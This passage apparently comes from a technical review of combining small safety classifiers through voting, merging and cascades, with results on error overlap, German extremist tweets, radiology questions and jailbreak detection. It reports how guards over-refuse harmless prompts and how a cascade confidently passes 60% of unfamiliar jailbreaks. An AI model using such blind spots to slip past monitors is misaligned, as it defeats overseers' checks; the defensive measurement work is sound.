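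The same holds for a classifier with two verdicts. In the earlier example of 1,000 texts, the original made 150 errors, and quantization corrected 15 of them and added 17. The two versions therefore share 135 errors, and their error correlation is 0.88. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two versions of a Qwen judge that differed only in the random seed used for training. Retraining a model therefore changes its errors far more than quantizing it does, though the errors of different models differed even more (a correlation of 0.24).

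*Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) reports a more favorable result for low-precision copies. An ensemble of them had the lowest loss at a moderate precision such as 5 bits, where the copies differed enough to complement each other without becoming too inaccurate. Loss measures the quality of the probabilities, so the improvement may reflect better confidence estimates more than fewer wrong verdicts.

### How correlated are real models' errors?

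*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested the jury theorem on nine large models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

Correlated errors make the share of wrong votes vary more from text to text, as if there were fewer voters. With k voters, the equivalent number of independent ones is:

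effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For nine voters and r = 0.39, this gives 2.2. Adding voters with the same correlation can't raise it above 1/r, or 2.6. Hossain and colleagues point out that this number measures how much information the votes contain and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Ambiguous items explain only part of this overlap in errors. On the 179 items where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes.

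The Colombian questions show the same problem with more voters. The 15 models averaged 75% accuracy, and a majority vote reached 84.3%, which was lower than each of the four best models. The best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached at least 98%. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

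In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 smaller models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as judges. Each judge was given a solution and the reference answer, and had to classify the solution as correct or incorrect.

| Test | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Kohli, MNLI sentence pairs | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
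| Kohli, SNLI sentence pairs | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench answer pairs | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Laddha and colleagues, checking solutions | 3 | 89.61% | 89.55% |

The comparison in the last row was unfavorable to voting. Laddha and colleagues built their ensembles from the five most accurate judges, which all had 8 or 14 billion parameters. These judges came from only two families, Phi-4 and Qwen3, so any three of them included at least two from the same family.

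The last column also makes the single models look better than they would in practice, because the researchers picked the best one using the same items they used for the comparison. A developer has to choose in advance. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, measured this effect in every possible group of three from 30 models. The majority vote beat the group's best member in 10% of groups when Kim used the same questions to choose that member and to compare it with the vote. This rose to 19% when Kim used half the questions for the choice and the other half for the comparison. Choosing in hindsight therefore explains some of the single models' advantage, but the vote still lost or tied in 81% of groups.

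Other ways of counting the votes recovered little of the loss. Kohli weighted each model's vote by its accuracy, which raised the result on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. He also tried the Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI but lost 1.3 on MNLI, probably because it rates models as reliable when they agree on the same wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues tested rules that discount votes from models with overlapping errors and found none that reliably beat a plain majority.

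#### Do better models share more errors?

Accurate models tend to have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, this agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same architecture. More accurate pairs agreed more even after accounting for company and architecture. Safety classifiers have only two verdicts to choose from, so two that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often they are wrong on the same text.

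Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, removed the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent classifiers that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of texts and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is:

(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

For two equally accurate classifiers with two possible verdicts, this number equals the error correlation r. Goel and colleagues used a refined version that also compares the models' probabilities. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

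The evidence is mildly encouraging for voting among small classifiers. On the same 400 pairs of answers, Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.20 among five open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters and 0.56 among three leading commercial models. On 300 pairs of chatbot replies from a safety data set, the five open models had a correlation of 0.29. Their majority vote was right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the average model, which is much easier to beat than the best model.

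Mixing strong and weak models doesn't solve the problem. When Hossain and colleagues added the five open models to six commercial ones, the effective number of votes on the 400 pairs doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while three of the commercial models on their own reached 93.3%.

### Overlapping false alarms

Overlap between classifiers' errors has one advantage when a single flag is enough to block a text, because shared false alarms block fewer harmless texts in total. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on a 7-billion-parameter chatbot at 16-bit precision. With one safeguard at a time, between 8% and 39% of 100 harmless prompts went unanswered. In total, 60% went unanswered with at least one of the safeguards. That share would have been 81% if the refusals were independent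 and 39% if they overlapped completely. Some of the overlap comes from the chatbot itself, which refused 8% of the prompts with no safeguard.

When all seven safeguards ran together, the chatbot refused 83%, including 23 prompts that had got past each safeguard when it ran alone. Some of the safeguards change the chatbot's instructions or input, so they affect each other in ways that separate tests don't reveal. Guard models that only read a text and return a verdict don't interact like this. The safeguards also tended to fail on the same harmful requests, largely because some requests were harder whichever safeguards were in place.

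### Measuring the overlap before adding a classifier

A developer can estimate what a second classifier would add by running both on the same labelled texts and counting the errors they share, separately for harmful and harmless texts. Suppose each classifier misses 60 of 300 harmful texts. If their errors are independent, they will share about 12 misses. If they share 36, the correlation between their errors is 0.5. If they share all 60, the second classifier catches no harmful texts that the first misses.

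The texts that every member misses also limit any larger group. As Chen notes, a vote can't produce a right answer that none of the members gave. Averaging the members' probabilities doesn't help either unless the developer lowers the threshold, because probabilities that are all below 0.5 average below 0.5.

The best classifier to add to a vote is one with similar accuracy but a different base model and different training labels. Among such candidates, the best choice is the one that shares the fewest errors with the current voters. The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) follows this idea, using nine 4-bit classifiers to detect harmful German posts. Running all nine at once takes 50 to 75 GB of memory. On an 8 GB graphics card, these classifiers would have to run one after another, and each check would take correspondingly longer.

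## How have ensembles done against single larger models?

Votes among language models usually beat their average member but seldom beat the best one by much. The most favorable evidence comes from a German moderation contest, where votes among three mid-sized 4-bit classifiers scored slightly higher than a single 128-billion-parameter classifier. Direct comparisons between several 4-bit guards of a few billion parameters and one larger guard are hard to find, so the case for small ensembles depends on related tests like the German contest.

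### Nine classifiers for German tweets

The GermEval 2026 contest asked teams to find harmful content in tweets from a German right-wing extremist network. It had four tasks:

- Call to action: does the tweet urge readers to do something specific?
- Democratic order: does it contain nothing relevant, legitimate criticism, illegal agitation, or a call to overthrow the state?
- Violence: does it threaten, call for, approve of or glorify violence, or refer to it in another worrying way?
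- Defamation: does it meet the standard of German criminal law?

In each task, 87% to 97% of the tweets belong to the largest class. The contest used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a class with a few dozen tweets counts as much as one with thousands.

The system in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* came first on all four tasks. It gives each tweet the most common label among the outputs of nine classifiers. The classifiers differ in three ways. They use five base models: two versions of the German LLäMmlein-7B, Ministral-8B, Phi-4-14B and a Mistral model with 128 billion parameters. Some generate the label as text, while others have a classification head. Some were trained on all four tasks and others on only one. For the democratic order and violence tasks, the team also trained classifiers without the largest class, "nothing", so they cannot output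 that label.

All the classifiers run at 4 bits. The team fine-tuned them with QLoRA, which keeps the 4-bit weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights. The nine voters form three groups of three. Voters in a group share a base model, a training method and a set of classes, but each was trained on a different 80% of the data. The team also had GPT-5.4 write 2,634 artificial tweets for the rare classes and used these tweets only for training.

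The team entered the contest six times. The table shows macro-F1 on the hidden test set for their best entry made only of mid-sized models and their best entry that included the 128-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Mid-sized models only | With the 128B model |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 89.17 (6 voters) | 89.56 (9 voters) |
| Democratic order | 68.67 (12 voters) | 71.63 (9 voters) |
| Violence | 54.84 (9 voters) | 51.12 (9 voters) |
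| Defamation | 83.02 (9 voters) | 80.58 (9 voters) |

The winning entries for violence and defamation used only mid-sized models. The winning entries for the other two tasks included the large model, but its advantage on calls to action was only 0.4 points. The comparison somewhat favors the mid-sized models, because their column shows the best of four or five tries, while the other column shows the best of one or two.

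Even the 3-point gaps are uncertain. If the test set has the same proportions as the training data, only about 11 of its 3,165 tweets on democratic order call for overthrowing the state. Classifying one more of these correctly can raise macro-F1 by nearly 2 points. The team trained each classifier only once and ran no significance tests, so how much the scores vary between runs is unknown.

### Three mid-sized models against one large one

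The team submitted only ensembles, so no single model has a score on the hidden test. Their cross-validation results are more useful for comparing ensembles with single larger models. They split the training data into five parts and trained each kind of classifier five times, leaving out a different part each time and testing on it. Only one classifier in each group had not been trained on a given tweet, so each group cast one vote, and the results come from votes among three classifiers, not nine.

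The table compares such votes with single classifiers. The single-model figures are averages over the five parts, while the vote figures cover all the tweets at once. All the models ran at 4 bits.

| Task | 128B, prompted only | Best mid-sized model, fine-tuned | 128B, fine-tuned | Vote of three mid-sized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action | 79.0 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| Democratic order | 34.2 | 66.7 | 68.2 | 68.4 |
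| Violence | 34.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 | 57.2 |
| Defamation | 69.4 | 80.9 | 81.5 | 82.1 |

The votes scored 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than the fine-tuned 128-billion-parameter model, although the three models in each vote have only 23 to 29 billion parameters combined. Some of that lead is luck, because the team picked these combinations from many candidates partly for their cross-validation scores. The comparison also favors the votes because the team, to save computation, trained the large model for at most three passes through the data, compared with ten for most of the others.

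Fine-tuning mattered far more than voting. A single fine-tuned mid-sized model beat the prompted 128-billion-parameter model by 7 to 32 points, and voting added another 1 to 4 points. For a developer with labelled examples, fine-tuning one model is a better first step than building an ensemble.

Cross-validation scores can also be misleading. The table leaves out votes that include a classifier unable to answer "nothing", because their scores dropped on the hidden test. On democratic order, one such vote among mid-sized models scored 72.4 in cross-validation but 64.4 on the hidden test, the lowest of the team's six entries, because it flagged too much. On violence, the three entries with the highest cross-validation scores all did worse on the hidden test than the team's first and simplest entry.

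### Did the voters make different errors?

The Nürnberg team credits its success to voters that fail on different tweets. As evidence, it measured the nine voters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.83 on calls to action and only 0.14 on democratic order, where the choice of voters also affected the score most.

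However, much of the disagreement on democratic order arises because three of the nine voters can't answer "nothing", which is the right answer for about 87% of tweets. Those three are bound to disagree with the others on most tweets, so the disagreement doesn't show that the voters' errors are independent. The team had no labels for the hidden test set, so they couldn't count shared errors there.

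The extra votes seldom affected the result. The first six voters were unanimous on about nine tweets in ten. The last three could change the outcome only if at least two of the six dissented, which happened on 3.5% to 7.1% of tweets. The last three changed 23% to 36% of these close decisions on three of the tasks and 71% on democratic order. In the two yes-or-no tasks, most of the changes were from harmless to harmful. A lower threshold would also have caught more harmful tweets, so it may have achieved some of the gain without extra voters.

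In cross-validation, dropping the third group lowered macro-F1 by 2.3 points on calls to action, 8.3 on democratic order, 5.7 on violence and 3.6 on defamation. These figures overstate the value of a third vote because of how the system handles ties. Each group has one vote, so dropping a group leaves two, and the system settles ties in favor of the largest class. A tweet then gets a harmful label only if both voters choose it. The team's first entry was a two-model vote of this kind, and in cross-validation it scored 1 to 3 points lower than the best single mid-sized model on every task.

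The results also come from a single network of German extremists, with classes based partly on German criminal law. The team warns that anyone using the system on another platform or in another language must first test it again.

### Three-model votes on radiology questions

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. They chose four groups of three models in advance and compared the accuracy of each group's vote with that of its best member. The table shows accuracy when the models had only the question and when they also had passages retrieved from a radiology reference site.

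| Voters | Question only: vote | Best member | With passages: vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 at 4B, 14B and 32B | 80.0% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 32B, Mistral Large 675B | 80.0% | 82.9% | 86.5% | 87.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 32B | 86.5% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 675B, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.5% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 87.4% |

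In a third condition, the models received a doctor's explanation of the right answer with one distracting sentence added, and every vote scored between 94% and 95.5%. Over the twelve comparisons, the vote beat its best member once, by about one question, tied with it twice, and lost nine times, by up to six questions. Most of these gaps are small enough to be chance, and the researchers identified the best member on the same 200 questions, which favors that member. Even so, the results don't suggest that a vote is better than its strongest member.

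The Qwen3 group is the most relevant to a choice between small and large models. Combining the votes of the 4-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions gave the same accuracy as the 32-billion-parameter model alone on the bare questions, and was 1.5 points less accurate when the questions came with passages.

Wind and colleagues also counted high-risk errors, wrong answers that could plausibly harm a patient. Voting produced more of these errors than the safest member did in seven of the twelve comparisons and fewer in only one. Depending on the group and condition, all three models chose the same wrong answer on 1.5% to 9.0% of questions. The highest figure came from the group with the largest models, where about 18 of the vote's 26 errors in the condition with passages were unanimous. Doctors who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have had no warning of these unanimous errors.

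### Asking one model several times

A developer with room for only one model can ask it the same question repeatedly and take the most common answer. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 models of 2 to 685 billion parameters, using 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. Voting improved the average accuracy of 18 of the models. Vicuna-7B, an older model whose answers varied a lot, gained the most. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed because it nearly always repeated its answer. Vicuna-13B, which was right only 30% of the time, lost 0.6 points.

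Wind and colleagues asked eight models each radiology question up to 20 times. Average accuracy rose by 0.7 points with the question alone, 0.4 with passages and 0.1 with the doctor's explanation.

These gains probably wouldn't carry over to most guard models. When software picks answers at random according to the model's probabilities, a vote removes some of the randomness. Suppose a model gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.6. A single random answer is right 60% of the time, and a majority of five is right 68% of the time. Software that always takes the more probable answer is right every time on such a question, after a single run. If the wrong answer is more probable, voting makes an error more likely. A guard that puts its verdict in the first word gives the same verdict every time if the developer reads the scores for the two possible verdicts and applies a threshold,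 so repeating the question adds nothing.

Repeated votes could still help a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because different chains of reasoning can lead to different verdicts. However, the model has to generate its full reasoning for each vote.

### Ensembles built from guard models

Some researchers have built ensembles specifically for content moderation. An early example is *AEGIS* (2024), by Ghosh, Varshney and Galinkin at Nvidia. They collected about 26,000 exchanges between people and language models, had human annotators label them under 13 main and 9 rarer categories of risk, and fine-tuned several guard models on the labelled data. They proposed combining these models with weights that change during use.

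A standard method of this kind starts with equal weights. After each text whose true label becomes known, it updates every classifier's weight:

new weight = old weight × exp(−η × loss)

The loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and η sets how quickly the weights change. Classifiers that keep making errors soon have little influence. The method is called "no-regret" because its average loss approaches that of the best single classifier. With N classifiers, T texts and a well-chosen η, the expected number of extra errors is at most:

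√(T × ln N / 2)

For three classifiers and 10,000 texts, that is 74 extra errors, or 0.7% of the texts. The guarantee is useful when a developer doesn't know which guard suits their traffic, or when the traffic changes. But it only ensures accuracy close to the best member's, and it requires a steady supply of correct labels, which is rarely available on a phone or home computer.

Other ensembles divide the work among specialists. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues) combines seven classifiers that each specialize in one online community, or five that each specialize in one kind of rule violation. *JurEE not Judges* (2024) proposes an ensemble of small specialized encoders for checking exchanges with language models. A plain majority vote would work poorly with specialists, because if only one of five classifiers specializes in self-harm, the other four could outvote it on a message about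 self-harm.

### Merging several models into one

Merging averages the models' weights instead of their verdicts, so only one model has to run. If a weight is 0.70 in one model and 0.50 in another, it becomes 0.60 in the merged model, which needs no more memory or time than either original. The models must have the same architecture, and merging generally works best when they started from the same base model. Otherwise, weights in the same position may have unrelated functions.

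In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) merged small encoders that take up 0.8 or 1.1 GB at 16 bits, some trained on a single policy and others on many. A search program tried up to 50 ways of weighting up to six models and kept the one with the highest F1 on a separate set of texts. It also tested whether to merge all the parameters or only those in certain parts of the network.

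Merging improved only slightly on the best unmerged model, raising average F1 from 90.5 to 90.8 on seven public test sets and from 88.5 to 89.5 on four sets from the researchers' own company, DynamoAI. With a different encoder, the average on six public sets rose from 68.0 to 68.9. Training a model on many policies instead of one raised the average on the seven public sets much more, from 82.0 to 90.5.

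Merging added less than the 1 to 4 points that voting added for the German tweets, but the tasks and models differ too much for a fair comparison. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, so even half a point may be worthwhile for a developer who has already trained several versions of a guard. It makes sense to merge at full precision and quantize afterwards, because the average of two rounded weights often falls between the 16 levels that 4 bits allow.

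### What fits on one graphics card?

The fairest comparison gives the ensemble and the single model the same amount of memory. Counting its scales, a 4-bit model takes up about 4.5 bits per parameter, or 0.56 GB per billion parameters. If 1 GB of the card stays free for working memory, which should be enough for short texts, these options fit:

| Card | Total parameters | One model | Several models |
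|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | about 12B | one of 12B | three of 4B |
| 12 GB | about 19B | one of 14B | one of 8B and two of 5B |
| 24 GB | about 40B | one of 32B | one each of 7B, 8B and 14B |

The German results are the most relevant to the 24 GB card. A mid-sized voter in the Nürnberg system needs 5 to 10 GB to run, so three should just about fit, while the 128-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 85 GB. The team tested no single model between 14 and 128 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether one fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model would do better than the three voters.

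On an 8 GB card, a 12-billion-parameter guard isn't necessarily better than a single 4-billion-parameter one. In *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points lower than a 4-billion-parameter guard on 32,519 English texts. A developer should therefore test the best small guard alone before adding others.

Whether adding two more small guards would help depends on how much the guards' errors overlap. Suppose three classifiers each misjudge 20% of texts, and their errors have a correlation of 0.29, as Hossain and colleagues found for small and mid-sized open models on chatbot replies. If the three give one shared verdict on 29% of texts and independent verdicts on the rest, their majority vote is wrong on about 13% of texts. To match that, a single larger guard would have to make about a third fewer errors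 than each small one.

The *TRACE* tests showed that some guard families, such as Llama Guard 3, improve greatly with size, while others, such as Qwen3Guard, hardly improve beyond 4 billion parameters. Voting among small guards is more promising when their larger versions are barely better. The voters also need similar error rates on harmful and harmless texts. If one voter misses most harmful texts and another flags most harmless ones, as two of the models in *Safety-Flag* did, they often vote opposite ways and the third voter decides.

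Voters built on the same base model can also share one copy of it in memory, because the extra weights that QLoRA trains usually amount to about 1% of the model's size or less. The nine voters in the Nürnberg team's winning system for detecting violence use only two base models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Together these models take up about 8.4 GB, so in principle all nine voters could run on a 12 GB card. Each voter would still have to process every text separately.

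### How long does a vote take?

Each mid-sized voter in the German system took between 0.4 and 2.6 seconds per tweet on an RTX 2080 Ti, an older gaming card with 11 GB of memory. Voters with a classification head were faster than those that write out the label. LLäMmlein-7B, for example, took 0.42 seconds with a head and 2.57 seconds without one. Running nine voters one after another took roughly 6 to 13 seconds, depending on the combination.

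The 128-billion-parameter model took only 0.91 seconds, but it ran on an H200, a data-center card that costs far more than a home computer. The difference in speed is mostly due to the hardware, and the large model wouldn't fit on the gaming card. On the same card, three 4-billion-parameter guards should take about as long as one 12-billion-parameter guard, because the time needed to process a text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

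The delay becomes much longer if the voters don't all fit in memory and the computer has to reload each one for every message, which would be impractical for a live chat. Someone checking a forum's archive overnight can avoid most of that delay by running one voter over all the posts before loading the next.

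## When does it help to pass uncertain cases to a larger model?

A larger model can correct errors only on the texts it receives, so passing it uncertain cases helps when the small classifier is uncertain about most of the texts it gets wrong and the larger model judges those texts better. Errors caused by quantization usually meet both conditions, but errors on unfamiliar attacks often don't, because a small classifier can label these attacks safe with high confidence.

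F1 scores in this section are out of 100.

### How a cascade works and what it costs

A cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which a cheap one decides the clear cases and a costlier one decides the rest. With two stages, it works like this:

1. The small classifier gives every text a harm probability.
2. The software flags texts above an upper threshold and passes texts below a lower one.
3. It sends (escalates) everything in between to the larger model, whose verdict is final.

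Every text incurs the cost of the small model, c₁, and a share e of texts also incurs the cost of the larger one, c₂:

average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

If the small model costs 1 unit per text, the larger one costs 8 and the cascade escalates 20% of texts, the average cost per text is 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6. Running the larger model on every text would cost 8, and a vote among three small models would cost 3. At these prices, the cascade is cheaper than the larger model alone as long as it escalates fewer than 87.5% of texts.

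A cascade saves computation but not memory, since both models have to be kept in memory. At 4 bits, guards with 1 and 8 billion parameters take up about 4.5 GB together, compared with 4 GB for the larger one alone.

### The misses that never reach the larger model

Suppose the small model confidently passes 10% of harmful texts. The larger model never sees them, so the cascade misses at least 10% of harmful texts however good the larger model is. If a is the share of harmful texts that the small model confidently passes, u is the share it escalates and m₂ is the larger model's miss rate on the escalated ones, then:

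miss rate = a + u × m₂

If the small model confidently passes 10% of harmful texts (a) and sends another 20% (u) to the larger model, which misses 15% of those (m₂), the cascade misses 13% of harmful texts. False alarms have a similar limit, because the larger model never sees the harmless texts that the small one confidently flags.

Lowering the lower threshold reduces the miss limit but sends more texts to the larger model. The table uses the bell-curve classifier from the section on base rates, which misses 10% of harmful texts when it flags 5% of harmless ones. In the table, one text in 100 is harmful, and the upper threshold is set so that the small model confidently flags only 0.1% of harmless texts.

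| Texts escalated | Average cost | Lowest possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1.1 | 27% |
| 5.3% | 1.4 | 10% |
| 10.3% | 1.8 | 5% |
| 20.2% | 2.6 | 2% |

In the last row, suppose the larger model misses 10% of the harmful texts it receives and flags 5% of the harmless ones. The cascade then misses about 7% of all harmful texts and flags about 1.1% of harmless ones. The small classifier alone would have to miss about 26% of harmful texts to reach the same false-alarm rate.

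These figures assume that harm scores fall off smoothly, so that few harmful texts get very low scores. Real classifiers can do worse. If a developer passed the less confident half of the verdicts in *Safety-Flag* to a perfect second model, 16% to 38% of the errors would still remain, depending on the first model. The value of a cascade therefore depends on how well low confidence identifies errors.

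### Choosing which texts to escalate

#### Distance from the threshold

The simplest signal for escalating a text is how close its harm probability is to the threshold, which requires no extra model. Some systems instead use entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is split between the verdicts. With two verdicts, entropy and closeness to 0.5 rank texts in the same order. An entropy cutoff of 0.5 bits, for example, escalates every text with a harm probability between 0.11 and 0.89.

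Temperature scaling doesn't change how texts rank by uncertainty, so it has no effect if a developer always escalates the most uncertain 20% of texts. If the developer uses a fixed confidence cutoff instead, a temperature above 1 moves more texts into the uncertain range, so more are escalated.

#### Disagreement among small models

In agreement-based cascading, several small models judge each text, and the software escalates it to the larger model when they disagree. The larger model never sees the harmful texts that all the small models pass, so the share of such texts is the miss limit. If two classifiers each miss 20% of harmful texts and flag 10% of harmless ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 12%. They disagree on 9% of harmless texts, so if harm is rare and the larger model takes 8 times as much compute as a small one, the average compute per text is about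 2 + 0.09 × 8 = 2.7 times that of one small model.

One such classifier could do slightly better at the same cost. If its scores follow the bell curves, escalating 20% of texts costs 2.6 and gives a limit of 10%. If errors are independent, escalating on disagreement does slightly better, with a limit of 4% at a cost of 3.4, compared with about 5% for the single classifier. Disagreement is more attractive when a classifier returns only a label, because there is no score from which to measure distance.

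#### A trained router

Low confidence shows that the small model may be wrong, but not whether the larger one would be right. Some texts are hard for both, and escalating them wastes compute. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a router to find the texts on which the larger model would help.

The small model was the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, and the larger one was the 8-billion-parameter version. The paper doesn't mention quantization. The researchers ran both models on WildGuardMix's training data and labelled a text 1 if only the larger model classified it correctly, and 0 otherwise. One text labelled 1 contained a question about hiding a body in the video game *Hitman* and a chatbot's harmless answer. Only the small model flagged the exchange.

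The router is a small three-layer neural network. It takes as input the vector that the small guard has already computed for its verdict, so it adds little computation. Texts labelled 1 were rare, so the team used a language model to write seven paraphrases of each training example and trained the router on batches with roughly equal numbers of each label.

On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard had an F1 of 67 and the larger one 71. A perfect router, which escalates a text only when the small guard is wrong and the larger one is right, would reach an F1 of 81 while escalating only 5.1% of the texts (about 86 of 1,689). It would beat the larger guard because it keeps the small guard's correct verdicts on texts that the larger one gets wrong. But such a router would have to know the right answers in advance.

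Lee and colleagues measured how well real signals identify texts on which escalation would correct an error. The F1 scores below are averages over six test sets. The second column uses the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian as the larger model.

| Signal | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Granite Guardian, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 34.7 | 36.5 |
| Entropy after temperature scaling | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| Entropy after contextual calibration | 29.5 | 32.1 |
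| Entropy after batch calibration | 20.2 | 24.2 |
| Trained router | 49.6 | 52.7 |

The router did best on average, but plain entropy beat it on the OpenAI Moderation set, by 42 to 35 with the larger Llama Guard. The entropy rules were also at a disadvantage because they all used the same fixed cutoff of 0.5 bits. Temperature scaling can't have worsened the order of the texts, so its low score must come from where the cutoff fell. A tuned cutoff might have narrowed the router's lead.

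If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of about 50 would mean that half of the escalated texts gain nothing and half of the correctable errors remain. The cascade still reached about the same F1 as the larger Llama Guard alone and added less delay than the entropy rules, which escalated more texts without any benefit. With Granite Guardian, the router had the better trade-off between delay and F1 on four of the six test sets. On the other two, it was faster but improved F1 slightly less than some entropy rules did.

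The paper also proves a limit on the harm that routing errors can do:

loss with the router ≤ loss with perfect routing + M × √(share of texts routed wrongly)

Here loss means log loss, and M measures how far the two guards' losses typically differ on a text. Because of the square root, the developer has to cut routing errors to a quarter to halve the possible extra loss.

The router depends on the small guard's own vectors. When Lee and colleagues replaced them with vectors from a separate encoder, the router overfitted badly, doing well on its training examples but poorly on new ones. Adding the larger guard's vectors improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the larger guard on everything. For a 4-bit guard, it makes sense to train the router on the 4-bit version's vectors, since rounding changes them.

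#### A second model that checks the verdict

A separate model can read the text and the guard's verdict and predict whether the verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, tested this at Microsoft for services whose staff may not read users' messages. They used 13 data sets and always tested the checking model on one that was not in its training data. Many of the sets contain prompt injections, which guards trained on harmful content often miss.

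The table shows the guards' accuracy and how often three kinds of checking model correctly predicted whether a guard's verdict was right. GPT-5.4 received instructions and ten examples, and its column shows the best of three setups. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model that the team fine-tuned. The last checker is a tiny network that reads an embedding, a vector that summarizes the text.

| Guard | Guard alone | GPT-5.4 | Phi-4 | Embedding network |
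|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, 2B | 58% | 84% | 73% | 73% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 68% | 79% | 76% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 69% | 83% | 76% | 70% |

There are only two possible verdicts, so predicting that one is wrong amounts to giving the other. Each checker's percentage is therefore also the accuracy it would reach by reversing the guard's verdict whenever it predicts an error. Having GPT-5.4 check every verdict is much the same as running it on every text, which a cascade is meant to avoid. The embedding network takes little compute, but it improved accuracy by only 1 to 3 points for the two stronger guards, and its embeddings came from an OpenAI service.

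Faulkner and colleagues suggest accepting the verdicts that the checker rates highest and sending the others to a stronger guard. They didn't test the second step, but in their results the best checkers could accept only 24% to 36% of verdicts, depending on the guard, while keeping errors among those verdicts at or below 10%. The other 64% to 76% would go to the larger model. At the prices in the first example, this would cost an average of 6.1 to 7.1 per text, not counting the checker, compared with 8 for the larger model alone.

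The checkers' probabilities were also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, with an expected calibration error of at least 20%, so a developer should use them only to rank verdicts.

### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a cascade for jailbreaks that does most of its work on an ordinary processor. It has three stages:

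- A list of text patterns catches obvious attacks.
- LightGBM, a classifier made of many decision trees, judges the remaining prompts by the frequency of words and word fragments. It decides when its score is below 0.35 or above 0.65.
- Mamba-130M, a language model with 0.13 billion parameters, decides the rest on a graphics card. Its size of 520 MB corresponds to 32 bits per parameter.

The team tested the pipeline on prompts from the same nine collections as the training data, on versions of those prompts with altered spelling and invisible characters, and on five collections kept out of training.

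| Test prompts | F1, LightGBM alone | F1, Mamba alone | F1, pipeline | Share reaching Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96.8 | 96.0 | 91.1 | 1.9% |
| Altered | 94.8 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 3.8% |
| Unfamiliar | 41.2 | 98.1 | 57.3 | 20.3% |

On familiar prompts, the pipeline did worse than either of its main parts. The drop appeared when the team put the patterns in front of LightGBM, before any prompt reached Mamba, so escalation didn't cause it. The patterns classified 18% of the prompts, and no later stage could correct their mistakes.

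The unfamiliar prompts illustrate the miss limit. Mamba alone missed only 2.5% of these 3,196 attacks, but the pipeline missed 1,910, or 60%, because LightGBM had confidently passed nearly all of those it missed. Many words in these attacks were absent from LightGBM's training data, so it detected little sign of harm. Without the third stage, the pipeline missed 72% of the attacks. Majhi and colleagues describe this figure as the share that LightGBM confidently passed, but it includes 397 attacks that LightGBM escalated and Mamba caught.

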